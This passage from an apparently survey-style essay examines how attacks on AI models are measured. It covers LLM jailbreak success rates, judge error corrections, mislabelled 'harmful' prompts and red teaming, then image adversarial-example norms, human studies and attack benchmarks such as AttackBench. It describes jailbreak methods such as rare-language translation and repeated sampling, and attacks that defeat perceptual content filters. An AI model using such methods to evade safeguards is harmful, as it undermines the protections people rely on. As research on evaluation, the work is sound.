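System B's measured attack success rate is 14 points higher, even though attacks succeed equally often on both systems. The judge misses more successful attacks on System A and raises more false alarms on System B. A comparison can therefore be unfair even if the same judge scores every model and is equally accurate on each.

Judges appear to err differently on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues that scored one attack with two judges. The attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a judge based on ChatGPT. Unless the judges applied different definitions of harm, at least one ranked the models wrongly.

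Researchers who know a judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

estimated α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models. The correction gives 0.50 for both systems in the table. It requires people to label a sample of responses by hand, which takes time, so researchers may be tempted to measure the judge's error rates on one model and reuse them for others.

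*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this shortcut can do more harm than good. In the example, applying System B's error rates to System A gives (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.60, or about 0.27, which widens the apparent gap between the two systems from 14 points to 23. In one of Fiedler's tests, on biology questions, a shared correction led to the confident conclusion that the less accurate of two models was better. Fiedler's judges marked answers as correct or incorrect rather than harmful or harmless, but the arithmetic is the same.

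The correction also magnifies other errors when the judge is poor. If TPR exceeds FPR by only 0.1, a two-point error in the measured rate becomes a 20-point error in the corrected one.

False positives accumulate over repeated tries just as real successes do. Nguyen and colleagues imagine a judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, with independent errors. Even if the model never misbehaved, this judge would report success on about 39.5% of requests after 50 tries per request, and about 98% after 392.

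Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each. They scored the responses with a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a language model following written criteria. With one response per request, the success rate was 0% under all three methods. With 100 responses, it was 100% under the phrase search, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the language model. One researcher's informal reading put it at about 42%. Repetition seems to have produced some harmful answers, but the reported rate was twice as high with the phrase search as with the language model.

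The ranking of attacks also depended on the judge. Across three models, an attack that translates requests into less common languages scored 96.0% with the phrase search, 62.7% with the classifier and 2.7% with the language model. It ranked first of eight attacks with the first two judges and last with the third. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 responses only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor any help to an attacker. The classifier was stricter than the language model on another attack, which scored zero with the classifier and 37.3% with the language model.

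### Checking judges against people

Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels, so they could show that judges disagree but not how often each is wrong. Leo Schwinn and colleagues collected such labels for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). They ran five attacks on four open models and selected the responses that one automated judge classified as harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these responses and found 1,437 (about 22%) harmful. The labellers counted partial help and even instructions that wouldn't work as harmful, so the figure isn't low because they required accurate instructions.

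Four other judges then rated a sample of these responses in which half were harmful. On average, they were right only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. One widely used judge correctly rated 45% of one model's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of another's.

These results apply to hard cases. The sample leaves out every response the first judge dismissed, including the many plain refusals that almost any judge would recognise, so accuracy over all responses would be much higher. But flagged responses are the ones counted as successes, so mistakes among them matter most.

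The researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also labelled harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved an attack that generates up to 10,000 responses per request from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction is rough. It can only lower a rate, because nobody labelled the responses the judge did not flag, and some of those may have been harmful. It may also lower some rates too much, since a request with several flagged responses is more likely to be a real success than a request with one.

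Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. It worked better to collect several flagged responses for each request before counting it as a success.

Some responses never get a verdict, for example because the judge refuses to read them or its output is unusable. Suppose an attack makes 100 attempts, and the judge scores 40 as successes and 40 as failures but leaves 20 unscored. The success rate is 40% if researchers count the unscored attempts as failures and 50% if they exclude them. If all 20 were real successes, it would be 60%. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, warn that counting unscored responses as failures hides the most evasive and severe ones in particular.

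### "Harmful" prompts that break no policy

Even with a perfect judge, the attack success rate would be misleading if the test prompts were poor. Chu and colleagues used 160 prompts that were meant to break the usage policies of major AI companies. When they sent the prompts unmodified, between 31% and 52% succeeded on the first try, depending on the model, and in some categories between 80% and 94% did. Either the models were remarkably unsafe or many of the prompts weren't harmful.

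Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found many that no reasonable policy would forbid. One is a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and another is a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. A model that answers them is behaving correctly, but the benchmark counts each answer as a successful attack.

Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts in this category with the policy that was probably in force at the time. They found one prompt where complying would clearly break the policy, two where it clearly would not, and seven borderline cases. Many of the prompts begin with "Can you", so a model could answer that it can do the task without doing it.

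In the sample responses that Chu and colleagues published, Llama 3 refused the one prompt that clearly broke the policy. A model that refused only that prompt and answered the other nine would have an attack success rate of 90% in this category, even though it avoided the only clear violation.

Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar weakness. If a model fails on 60% of the prompts about crime and 30% of those about hate speech, the crime prompts may be easier to answer without causing harm. If both sets were random samples of what users ask, the comparison would show which kind of misbehaviour is more common in use, but not which safeguard is weaker.

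Removing prompts whose responses are hard to judge also changes the estimand. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also provides a set of 41 requests on which the judges averaged 70% accuracy, compared with less than 60% on the full set. Such a set gives more reliable scores, but for a narrower range of harms. If judges find subtle propaganda harder to recognise than explicit violence, a model that writes propaganda freely could do well on it.

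### Choosing simpler goals

Schwinn and colleagues would avoid much of this trouble by testing for behaviour that anyone can check. A researcher could test whether an attack makes a model use a particular slur, since software can search for a word far more reliably than a judge can assess harm. Or a company could train a model to withhold a secret key unless the user enters a hidden trigger. Researchers would then know that a successful input exists, so failing to find it would show that the attack is weak, much as failing with an unlimited perturbation budget does for images.

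They also want separate scores for separate harms. Some benchmarks combine copyright violations with dangerous instructions in one total. If a developer never trained a model to avoid quoting copyrighted text, its failures there reflect a design choice and are weak evidence of how well it resists attack.

In the judge-error formula, a checkable goal brings TPR close to 1 and FPR close to 0, so the expected success rate is close to α. But α may no longer measure anything people care about. Chouldechova and colleagues give the extreme example of defining bad behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A program could measure that perfectly, but the result would give no information about safety.

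Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge the risk. They note that image defences which did well against norm-bounded attacks often failed against simple colour changes, and that people reworded harmful requests in easy ways that automated attacks had missed. They therefore propose simple goals as an addition to realistic tests. Simple goals seem sensible for comparing how well attack algorithms search, but they are less useful to a company deciding whether to release a model.

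Rando and colleagues take a similar position. They ask each paper to state whether it studies a real security problem or tries to advance scientific understanding, and they recommend formal, well-defined problems for the second purpose. In their view, researchers who can't make progress on such problems are unlikely to make progress on vaguer ones.

Their paper also presents opposing views. One is that the field left toy problems behind on purpose, because attackers of language models are unbounded. Another is that jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a chatbot should never give instructions for explosives, while an image classifier has to label some pictures "guacamole" and not others. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so even an absolute ban is hard to define and test.

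### Finding failures without measuring rates

Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a language model misbehave, often aims only to find a failure so that developers can fix it, not to measure anything. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such work from their criticism. It can provide an "existence proof" that a safeguard fails, and it can reveal kinds of failure nobody had thought to test for. Rando and colleagues likewise see value in showing that people can make a model produce harmful content, even if nobody can define harm precisely.

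A single confirmed failure avoids most of the statistical problems. Experts can read one response closely, so an automated judge's error rate isn't a concern. The prompt doesn't have to represent a population of requests, and it doesn't matter whether the tester needed one try or 392. If a model produces working instructions for a dangerous weapon even once, its developer has a problem whatever the success rate.

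The same reasoning supports scoring an attack by the best of many responses. Real attackers can try again, so the chance of at least one success in 392 tries may describe the danger better than the chance of success in one. Chouldechova and colleagues object to comparing such a figure with a single-response rate, not to the figure itself.

A list of failures can't show whether a new model is safer than the old one, because testers may find failures in both. A shorter list may only mean that they spent less time looking. Comparing the two models requires measuring how often or how easily each one fails, either with a success rate or with something like the expert hours needed to break it.

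## Whether a small perturbation norm means a harmless change

When researchers test a model within a norm ball, they assume that the original label is still correct for every image in the ball. They may also make the stronger assumption that a person wouldn't notice the change. Carlini and colleagues need only the weaker assumption. Several teams have tested both assumptions on people.

### Similar images with large norms

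An attacker can exceed every usual perturbation budget without changing anything a person would care about. For example, if a picture consists of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel switches every pixel between black and white. The two pictures look the same, but the norms of the change are the largest possible for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels: 3,072 for L0, about 55.4 for L2 and 1 for L∞.

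Shifting and rotating a photograph slightly can produce a large perturbation norm. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured the changes to two CIFAR-10 photographs that another team had altered in this way. A classifier labelled the altered dog a cat and the altered horse a truck. Each change had an L2 norm of at least 15.83 and an L∞ norm of at least 0.87, about 32 and 28 times the usual limits on perturbations. Defences designed for small-norm perturbations failed against these changes.

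The norm ball therefore leaves out many harmless changes. Defenders of the common standard already accept this, because they treat high robust accuracy as evidence only about changes inside the ball. A more serious problem for them would be if some images inside the ball no longer showed the same thing as the original, because robust accuracy would then count some correct answers as errors and some errors as correct.

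### Small norms and changed labels

Sharif and colleagues looked for such images in three online studies with 399 participants. Each participant labelled 25 small images, choosing from ten classes. One group saw unaltered images, another saw adversarial examples designed to fool only a classifier, and a third saw images with perturbations of about the same norm, designed to mislead people as well. The table gives the participants' average accuracy.

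| Study | Unaltered images | Designed to fool the model | Designed to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 4.5–5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the L0 study, a team member edited digits by hand, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average. These edits were enough to close a gap or erase a stroke, so people confidently read a different digit. Ordinary attacks change about as many pixels but scatter them so that the model's prediction changes while people still read the original digit. A perturbation with the same L0 norm can therefore be harmless or turn one digit into another.

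The L2 and L∞ results are less relevant to current practice, because their budgets were about 12 and 3 times, respectively, those now customary on CIFAR-10. Sharif and colleagues also point out that their results don't mean published attacks produce visible changes. They looked for the worst images the norm allows, which ordinary attacks aren't designed to find.

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested the assumption that small perturbations go unnoticed. They enrolled 68 people and analysed data from the 42 who passed all four attention checks. Each participant started with a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation until they could just see it.

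The experiment could rule out every norm of the form (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) at once. If a perturbation changes s values by the same amount a, its norm is

a × s^(1/p).

The median participant noticed a change to 288 red values scattered over the cat photograph at a = 62, but noticed a change to 288 red values around the cat's eyes at a = 37. If a norm predicted visibility, both changes would have become visible at the same a, whatever p is, because they alter the same number of values. The change around the eyes was easier to notice because people look at eyes, and no norm depends on where in the picture a change falls.

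The participants' data also ruled out L0, structural similarity (one of DEEPSEC's metrics) and distances between a neural network's internal features. The best fit was the 3-norm, which hardly anyone uses, and even its fit varied considerably between kinds of perturbation. Sen and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers on attacks, 27 of which used pixel norms. About half of those 27 did so because earlier papers had, and none gave evidence that the norms match human perception.

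A norm that measures visibility poorly can still set a safe limit if the budget is small enough that no perturbation within it is visible. The panda results suggest that the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 is roughly at that limit. The median L1 norm at which participants noticed a fast gradient sign perturbation was 1,068,581, an average of almost exactly 4 steps out of 255 for each of the image's 268,203 values. When the perturbation instead faded the whole picture towards grey, the median participant noticed it only at 9.5 steps.

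These participants could go back to the original photograph and compare. Someone moderating uploads usually can't, so they would probably miss larger changes. Three photographs are also a small sample.

### Changing the true class while the model's answer stays the same

An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer and leaves the true class alone. An invariance attack does the reverse. It turns a picture of a 3 into a picture of a 5, and the model still answers 3. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define such an example x′ by three conditions:

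- the model gives the same label as before, f(x′) = f(x);
- people give a different label, c(x′) ≠ c(x);
- the change is within the budget, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Robust accuracy counts the model's answer to such an image as correct, because the test keeps the original label.

To make these images on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues took a digit and searched the data set for the nearest image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then moved the original towards that image as far as the budget permitted. They made 100 images this way for each budget, and one of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

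| L∞ budget on MNIST | Automated attack | Edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Even perturbations within the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 can turn about a quarter of the digits into different ones, perhaps because people read a faint grey stroke on a black background as part of the digit.

Robust models did worse than an undefended model on these images. On the images that had changed class at a budget of 0.3, the undefended model matched the new human label 33% of the time, while Madry and colleagues' model, adversarially trained at the same budget, never matched it.

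A mathematical guarantee of robustness doesn't help when a perturbation changes an image's true class, because it only guarantees that the model keeps the original label. One defence has a correct proof that its accuracy is at least 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatically edited images at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the label people gave only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

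Training for a larger ε can make this worse. Suppose the nearest image that people would call a 5 is at an L∞ distance of 0.35 from a particular 3. A model trained to be robust at 0.3 can still learn to recognise the 5. A model that is fully robust at 0.4 must call that 5 a 3, which raises its robust accuracy. Neither model is guaranteed to recognise the 3 if its black background is changed to 0.45 grey, although people can still read it. No single ε can therefore include every harmless change and exclude every harmful one.

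Tramèr and colleagues confirmed the pattern by training models at budgets from 0 to 0.4. As the budget rose, ordinary robust accuracy rose too, but agreement with people on the invariance examples fell. A model trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one even on images changed by 0.3 or more, which exceeded its training budget. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped somewhat, but models trained at large budgets still did worse than the undefended model.

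MNIST is easy to criticise on these grounds because its perturbation budget is about ten times that of CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness. For ImageNet they give an example instead of an experiment. Pasting a pineapple over a goldfinch produced a perturbation with an L2 norm of 19, while random noise with the same norm was invisible. For CIFAR-10 they note that some defences aim for robustness to perturbations of 32/255, which are large enough for an attacker to blend one class into another.

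### How well people do on attacked CIFAR-10 images

The most direct evidence about the customary CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Its model leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, with 73.71% robust accuracy at that budget. AutoAttack fooled the model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members labelled the attacked versions of those images and then the unaltered ones. GPT-4, a language model that can read images, also labelled the attacked versions.

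If people got the other 7,371 images right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. That implies an accuracy of about 64% on the 2,629 images, 25 percentage points lower than on the same images before the attack.

Bartoldson and colleagues classified 727 of the images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the raters made the same mistake. For example, one attacked image of a horse no longer looked like a horse to most raters.

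| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Model's robust accuracy | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated human accuracy | 90.46% | 96.46% |

A model that labelled every attacked image as these people did would therefore score about 90%. The leading model is about 17 points below that score and 26 points below 100%. A model that scored well above 90% might be worse in practice, because it would have to give the original label to images that now show something else.

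The attack accounts for about 6.6 points of the 9.5-point shortfall. Nearly 3 points are due to ordinary labelling errors, since people also mislabelled about 11% of the unaltered versions.

Bartoldson and colleagues reached a similar limit without asking people to label images. They measured how robustness grows with model size, training data and the quality of synthetic images, then extrapolated the trend. Robustness levels off near 90%, and reaching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then available. An extrapolation that far is uncertain, but two very different methods gave almost the same figure, which lends it some support.

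The human estimate is rough too. Three raters from the research team are too few to represent people in general. Some of the 7,371 images that the model labelled "correctly" may also have changed class, which would lower the limit. The limit also depends on the model under attack. Meaningless noise that people can ignore is enough to fool a weak model, but fooling a strong one may require adding parts of another object.

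A 7% share of invalid images makes little difference to most comparisons on the leaderboard. It can't explain the 30-point gap between Madry and colleagues' 2017 model and the leader, for instance. It matters more at the top of the table, where the first two entries are only 0.61 points apart.

### Whether robustness carries over to other changes

Even if the norm ball doesn't exactly match the set of harmless changes, it could still be useful if models that do well inside it also resist other changes. Scionis and colleagues found that one L∞-trained model kept most of its accuracy under L2 attacks but little of it under L1 attacks. Attacks that don't limit any pixel norm are a harder test.

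Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 models on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them in ways that most had not met in training. Their new attacks optimise artificial fog, snow, a stripe-like texture and the frequencies that JPEG compression stores. They also used L1 attacks and elastic attacks, which bend the image slightly. For each attack, they compared a model's accuracy with the best that a model trained against that attack could achieve:

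score = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at six strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies at those strengths).

The last column of the table averages this score over the six unforeseen attacks.

| L∞ training budget (out of 255) | Clean accuracy | Score against L∞ | Score against unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
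| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against L∞ perturbations tripled the score against attacks the models had never seen, up to the customary budget of 4/255. This is good evidence for the common standard, since training on a simplified problem helped against other attacks. Between 4/255 and 16/255, the L∞ score rose by another 17 points while the score against unseen attacks fell by almost 5, so a researcher who looked only at the L∞ score would have picked the model that did worse against unseen attacks.

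Training against L2 attacks generalized better, with a top score of 50.7 against the unforeseen attacks. Training against L2 and L∞ together raised the top score only to 50.9 and took twice the computation. Kang and colleagues also tested AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits rather than attacks. It raised a standard network's score from 13.2 to 23.2, a much smaller gain than adversarial training gives, but it also slightly improved accuracy on clean images.

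Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, ran a larger comparison on CIFAR-10, with 16 defended models and nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. They also divided each model's accuracy by that of a model trained for the particular attack. On average over the 180 attacks, the best defence, trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together, scored 67.76 out of 100. The runner-up, trained on L2 attacks alone with a million extra synthetic images, scored 65.44.

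Against each model's worst attack, the best score was 3.30, and every model did worse than random guessing. The top models in this ranking had been trained against a learned perceptual distance, and their clean accuracy was only about 72%. Attacks that move pixels around were generally the hardest to resist, and no defence scored above 38.48 against elastic attacks.

The average suggests that defences learn something general. The worst-case figure matters more for security, but one very strong attack among the 180 is enough to give a model a low score. The worst-case figure would be more informative if people had confirmed that images from the strongest attacks still showed their original class.

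Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) report similar results in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They used L∞ attacks at 4/255 to retrain networks that judge which of two pictures is more like a third. One retrained network chose correctly on 74.3% of high-resolution pictures under L∞ attack and on 66.1% under L2 attacks, which it had not been trained on. The original network scored zero on both. On a set of small distorted image patches, the retrained network did much worse, scoring 19.0% under L∞ attack and 6.0% under L2.

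In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 fell when the attacks covered L1, L2 and L∞ together, even though the models had trained against all three. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that norm-bounded perturbations can't model the realistic ways images vary. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trains models against L∞ attacks and evaluates them on 23 types of perturbation across six data sets.

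Testing against more norms helps only if the results are summarized soundly. *Generalist++* (2025) reports "union robustness", which it defines as the average of a model's accuracies under L∞ and L2 attacks. Averaging over norms has the same problem as DEEPSEC's averaging over attacks.

### Replacing the norm with a learned distance

Structural similarity, an older alternative to pixel norms that is meant to match perception better, can rate different images as similar and similar-looking images as different. Sharif and colleagues found that it gave 0.89 out of 1 for two photographs of different animals, but only 0.77 for one of those photographs and a noisy copy of itself. It gave 0.36 for the slightly rotated horse and its original.

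Newer measures compare pictures using the internal features of a neural network. Researchers show people a reference picture and two others, ask which of the two is closer to the reference, and adjust the network to match their answers. According to Croce and colleagues, DreamSim, one of the best of these measures, matches people's choices 96.2% of the time on a standard test.

DreamSim is a neural network, so it is vulnerable to adversarial attacks. When Croce and colleagues changed the reference picture by at most 4/255 per pixel value, DreamSim's agreement with people fell to 0.5%. Guessing would give 50%, so the attack reversed nearly every judgement. An attack algorithm that searches for images within a small DreamSim distance could exploit the same weakness and return images that people would see as quite different from the original.

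Filters that rely on perceptual similarity measures are vulnerable too. A filter can detect pornography by comparing an uploaded picture with labelled examples and giving it the label of the closest match. With DreamSim as the measure, such a filter caught 95.6% of unsafe pictures before an attack and 5.4% after changes of at most 8/255. With one of Croce and colleagues' retrained networks, it caught 92.2% before and 75.0% after.

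The retrained networks are better substitutes. After further training on human choices, one agreed with people 95.3% of the time on the standard test and 85.6% under L∞ attack. But this robustness comes from training within an L∞ ball. The norm still determines which small changes the new measure ignores, so the measure shares some of the norm's faults.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfect distance is at least as hard as building a perfect classifier. Under a perfect distance, every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance and one labelled image of each class, a program could label any new image correctly by finding the closest example. An imperfect distance can still improve on L∞, but researchers have to check it against human judgment.

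Uncertainty about the right distance measure also affects the defender. In *Adversarial Examples and Metrics*, Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020) construct a classification problem that a small model can solve robustly if the developer knows before training which measure will limit the attacker. If the measure is chosen after training, no small model can be robust. The proof uses ideas from cryptography that assumes an opponent with limited storage.

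They designed this problem to be difficult, so it doesn't show that photographs have the same property, and the limit might not apply to a larger model. But it does show that a good enough training method isn't guaranteed to cover whatever measure turns out to be right. The low worst-case scores in MultiRobustBench are consistent with the same difficulty in practice.

### Asking people directly

Unrestricted attacks set no limit on the perturbation norm. They may recolour a wall or redraw part of a picture with an image generator, and their inventors often call the results imperceptible. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested images from six of these attacks on 346 people. Three of the attacks change colours, and three use diffusion models, a common kind of image generator. All six targeted an ImageNet classifier trained against L∞ attacks at 4/255.

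Each participant rated 50 real and 50 attacked pictures on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), without seeing the originals alongside. Before starting, participants had to pass a colour blindness test and show that they could spot obvious edits. Fazlija and colleagues also hid attention checks among the pictures.

They then used an equivalence test, in which the researcher has to show that the average ratings of real and attacked pictures differ by less than a set margin, here 0.2 points. None of the six attacks passed. An ordinary significance test could fail to find a difference just because few people took part, and that result might be misreported as proof that nobody can tell the pictures apart.

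Many papers on unrestricted attacks had relied on automated measures of image quality or hadn't checked quality at all. Removing the norm doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves attackers with no limit that anyone can calculate. The result matters less where nobody inspects the picture or where viewers don't mind, as in Gilmer and colleagues' example of a pirated boxing match.

Human studies are too slow to guide every step of an attack's search, but they are an affordable way to check the final images. A SCOOTER session takes about 18 minutes at £9 an hour, and 50 participants give stable averages, so testing one attack costs around £135 before fees. GPT-4o consistently flagged the images from four of the six attacks, so it could screen out some bad attacks before human testing. It was less reliable on the other two, so it couldn't replace people.

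### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Critics and defenders of the norm ball disagree about whether models with higher robust accuracy also make fewer mistakes on changes that people consider harmless, as they should if the ball is a good proxy. Each study so far has tested only part of this prediction. Sharif and colleagues used large budgets, Sen and colleagues studied only the point at which a change became visible, and Bartoldson and colleagues used one model and three raters.

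A fuller experiment would test perhaps 20 models with different defences, including some with none and some trained against several norms. Researchers would attack each model directly with L∞, L2 and L1 perturbations, small rotations, colour changes and image generators, at several strengths. They would also run invariance attacks, because ordinary attacks search only for images that fool the model.

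People who had never seen the originals would then say what each image shows and whether someone has altered it. The researchers would mix in unaltered images to measure ordinary mistakes. They would count an error whenever a model disagreed with a clear human majority, whether the model had wrongly changed its answer or wrongly kept it.

The number of images needed is manageable. If about 5% of images change class at a given budget, estimating that share to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,800 images. With ten people labelling each image, that makes 18,000 labels, about half as many as the ratings Fazlija and colleagues collected. Repeating this for every defence, attack and strength would require far more labels, so the researchers would probably start with the usual budgets and a few leading models.

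The results would show what share of images change class at each ε, and so the largest budget at which the original labels can be trusted. They would also rank the defences by ordinary robust accuracy and, separately, by agreement with people on kinds of change not used in training. If the two rankings mostly matched, the norm ball would be a good proxy despite its poor fit to perception. If models with higher robust accuracy did no better on the human-checked images, or did worse, a better L∞ score would no longer be a reason to expect a safer model.

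## Whether the ranking of attacks depends on the chosen settings

Papers that introduce an attack usually report that it beats earlier ones. Two such papers can contradict each other even if both report their results accurately. Suppose two teams test attacks A and B on the same model and images under L∞, with these success rates:

| | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 60% | 70% |
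| Attack B | 40% | 90% |

The paper that introduced attack A reports that A beats B by 20 points at a perturbation budget of 4/255, which is customary on ImageNet. The paper that introduced B reports a 20-point lead for B at 8/255, the customary budget on CIFAR-10.

If each success rate starts at zero and rises linearly between the values in the table, the curves cross at 6/255, where both attacks succeed on 65% of images, and A has the smaller median distance, about 3.3/255 against 4.8/255. Which attack has the higher average success rate depends on the range used. From 0 to 8/255, A averages 47.5% and B averages 42.5%. But if A reaches 80% at 12/255 and B reaches 100%, B has the higher average from 0 to 12/255, 60% against 57%.

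The budget is only one of the choices that researchers make when they compare attacks:

- the norm;
- the budget ε;
- the number of steps;
- the number of restarts from new random starting points;
- the loss that the attack tries to raise;
- the number of queries to the model;
- the software library;
- the model under attack;
- the subset of test images.

With just two options for each of nine settings, there are 512 possible experiments, and a paper has room for only a few. Some settings also interact. For example, an attacker limited to 1,000 steps could make one long run or ten runs of 100, and which split works better depends on the attack.

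### AttackBench and the optimality score

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to hold as many of these choices fixed as possible. They collected 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, from six public libraries and from the attack inventors' own code, and ran them on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. Each attack may make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image. A forward pass computes a prediction and a backward pass computes a gradient, so an attack that needs one of each per step gets 1,000 steps. The software counts the passes and blocks further progress at the limit. It also keeps the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run, because some implementations return the last one they tried even if an earlier one was better.

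The benchmark searches for the smallest perturbation with a fixed-budget attack by running the attack at ten successive budgets. It doubles the budget ε after a failure and halves ε after a success until it has an upper and a lower limit, then narrows the gap between them.

The score compares an attack's security evaluation curve with the best curve available. For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest distance that any attack in the benchmark found. These distances give the best curve, which reaches zero accuracy at some budget ε₀. If c is the model's clean accuracy, then

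optimality = (c × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (c × ε₀ − area under the best curve).

If c is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10, then c × ε₀ is 9. If the area under the best curve is 3 and the area under the attack's curve is 4.2, the attack scores (9 − 4.2)/(9 − 3), or 80%. An attack that always found the smallest known perturbation would score 100%. The final score is the average over all the models for a data set.

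Different versions of the same attack produced the most surprising results. AutoAttack relies on APGD, a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size.

| Test | Inventors' code | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1 | 90.9% | about 26% (library ART) |
| ImageNet, L2 | 36.2% | 95.9% (library AdvLib) |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 39.1% | 97.0% (library AdvLib) |

Cinà and colleagues traced the first gap to restarts. ART's version restarts five times by default, while the inventors' version starts only once. With five restarts at every ε, ART's version used up its 2,000 passes before trying the smaller values. The low score therefore results partly from the way the benchmark searches. In a test at one fixed ε with no limit on passes, extra restarts could only have helped.

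On ImageNet, the original APGD code used cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, while AdvLib's version used a loss based on the gaps between the model's highest outputs. A new attack could beat APGD easily or lose to it, depending on which version the researcher downloaded. But both versions scored about 97.5% on CIFAR-10 under L∞, so either the loss matters much more on ImageNet or the versions differ in some other way too.

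Coding errors also affected attack implementations outside DEEPSEC. Foolbox's version of one minimum-norm attack succeeded on only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images, even with no limit on the perturbation. Other versions crashed on certain inputs.

### What AttackBench's own ranking depends on

Cinà and colleagues used each implementation's default settings, with a few exceptions to stay within the pass limit. Their results are useful to someone who plans to download an attack and run it unchanged. They are weaker evidence about the underlying algorithm, since changing ART's restarts from five to one would probably recover much of the lost score.

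Attacks given the same number of passes can also take different amounts of time. In the CIFAR-10 tests under L1, APGD took about three times as long as PDPGD, another gradient attack, and scored slightly lower.

The score also depends on which attacks are in the benchmark, because they define the best curve. Suppose attack A scores 95% on one model and 80% on a second, while attack B scores 80% and 90%. A leads on average, by 87.5% to 85%. If someone adds a new attack strong enough to halve every older score on the first model, B leads by 65% to about 64%, though neither A nor B has changed. A new attack can also lower ε₀, which cuts off the right-hand part of every curve and can reverse the order of two attacks whose curves cross.

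Members of the benchmark's own team helped to design σ-zero, which ranked first under L0 on both data sets, and DDN, which ranked first under L2 on both. Two of them also wrote AdvLib, the library used for many of the best scores. This doesn't show that the ranking is wrong, and others can check it because the code is public. But attacks score higher when they find smaller distances, which is what σ-zero and DDN were designed to do.

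Despite these limits, the ranking is fairly stable near the top. The same attacks ranked first on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet under three of the four norms, and under L1 the top two attacks swapped places between the datasets. The top two scores on CIFAR-10 under L∞ were 97.6% and 97.5%, a difference too small to show that either attack is better.

### Building 576 attacks from common parts

A benchmark of published attacks can't easily show which part of an attack makes it work. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues split well-known attacks into components and recombined them. The components were four losses, three rules for choosing which input values to change, three norms, four optimisers (methods for turning gradients into steps), and two features that could each be on or off, a random start and a change of variables (a way to keep values in range). These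 combine into 576 attacks, of which only eight were already known.

They tested these attacks on seven data sets: three of images, two of network traffic, one of malware and one of phishing pages. They also charged attackers for computing time:

budget used = perturbation norm + θ × time.

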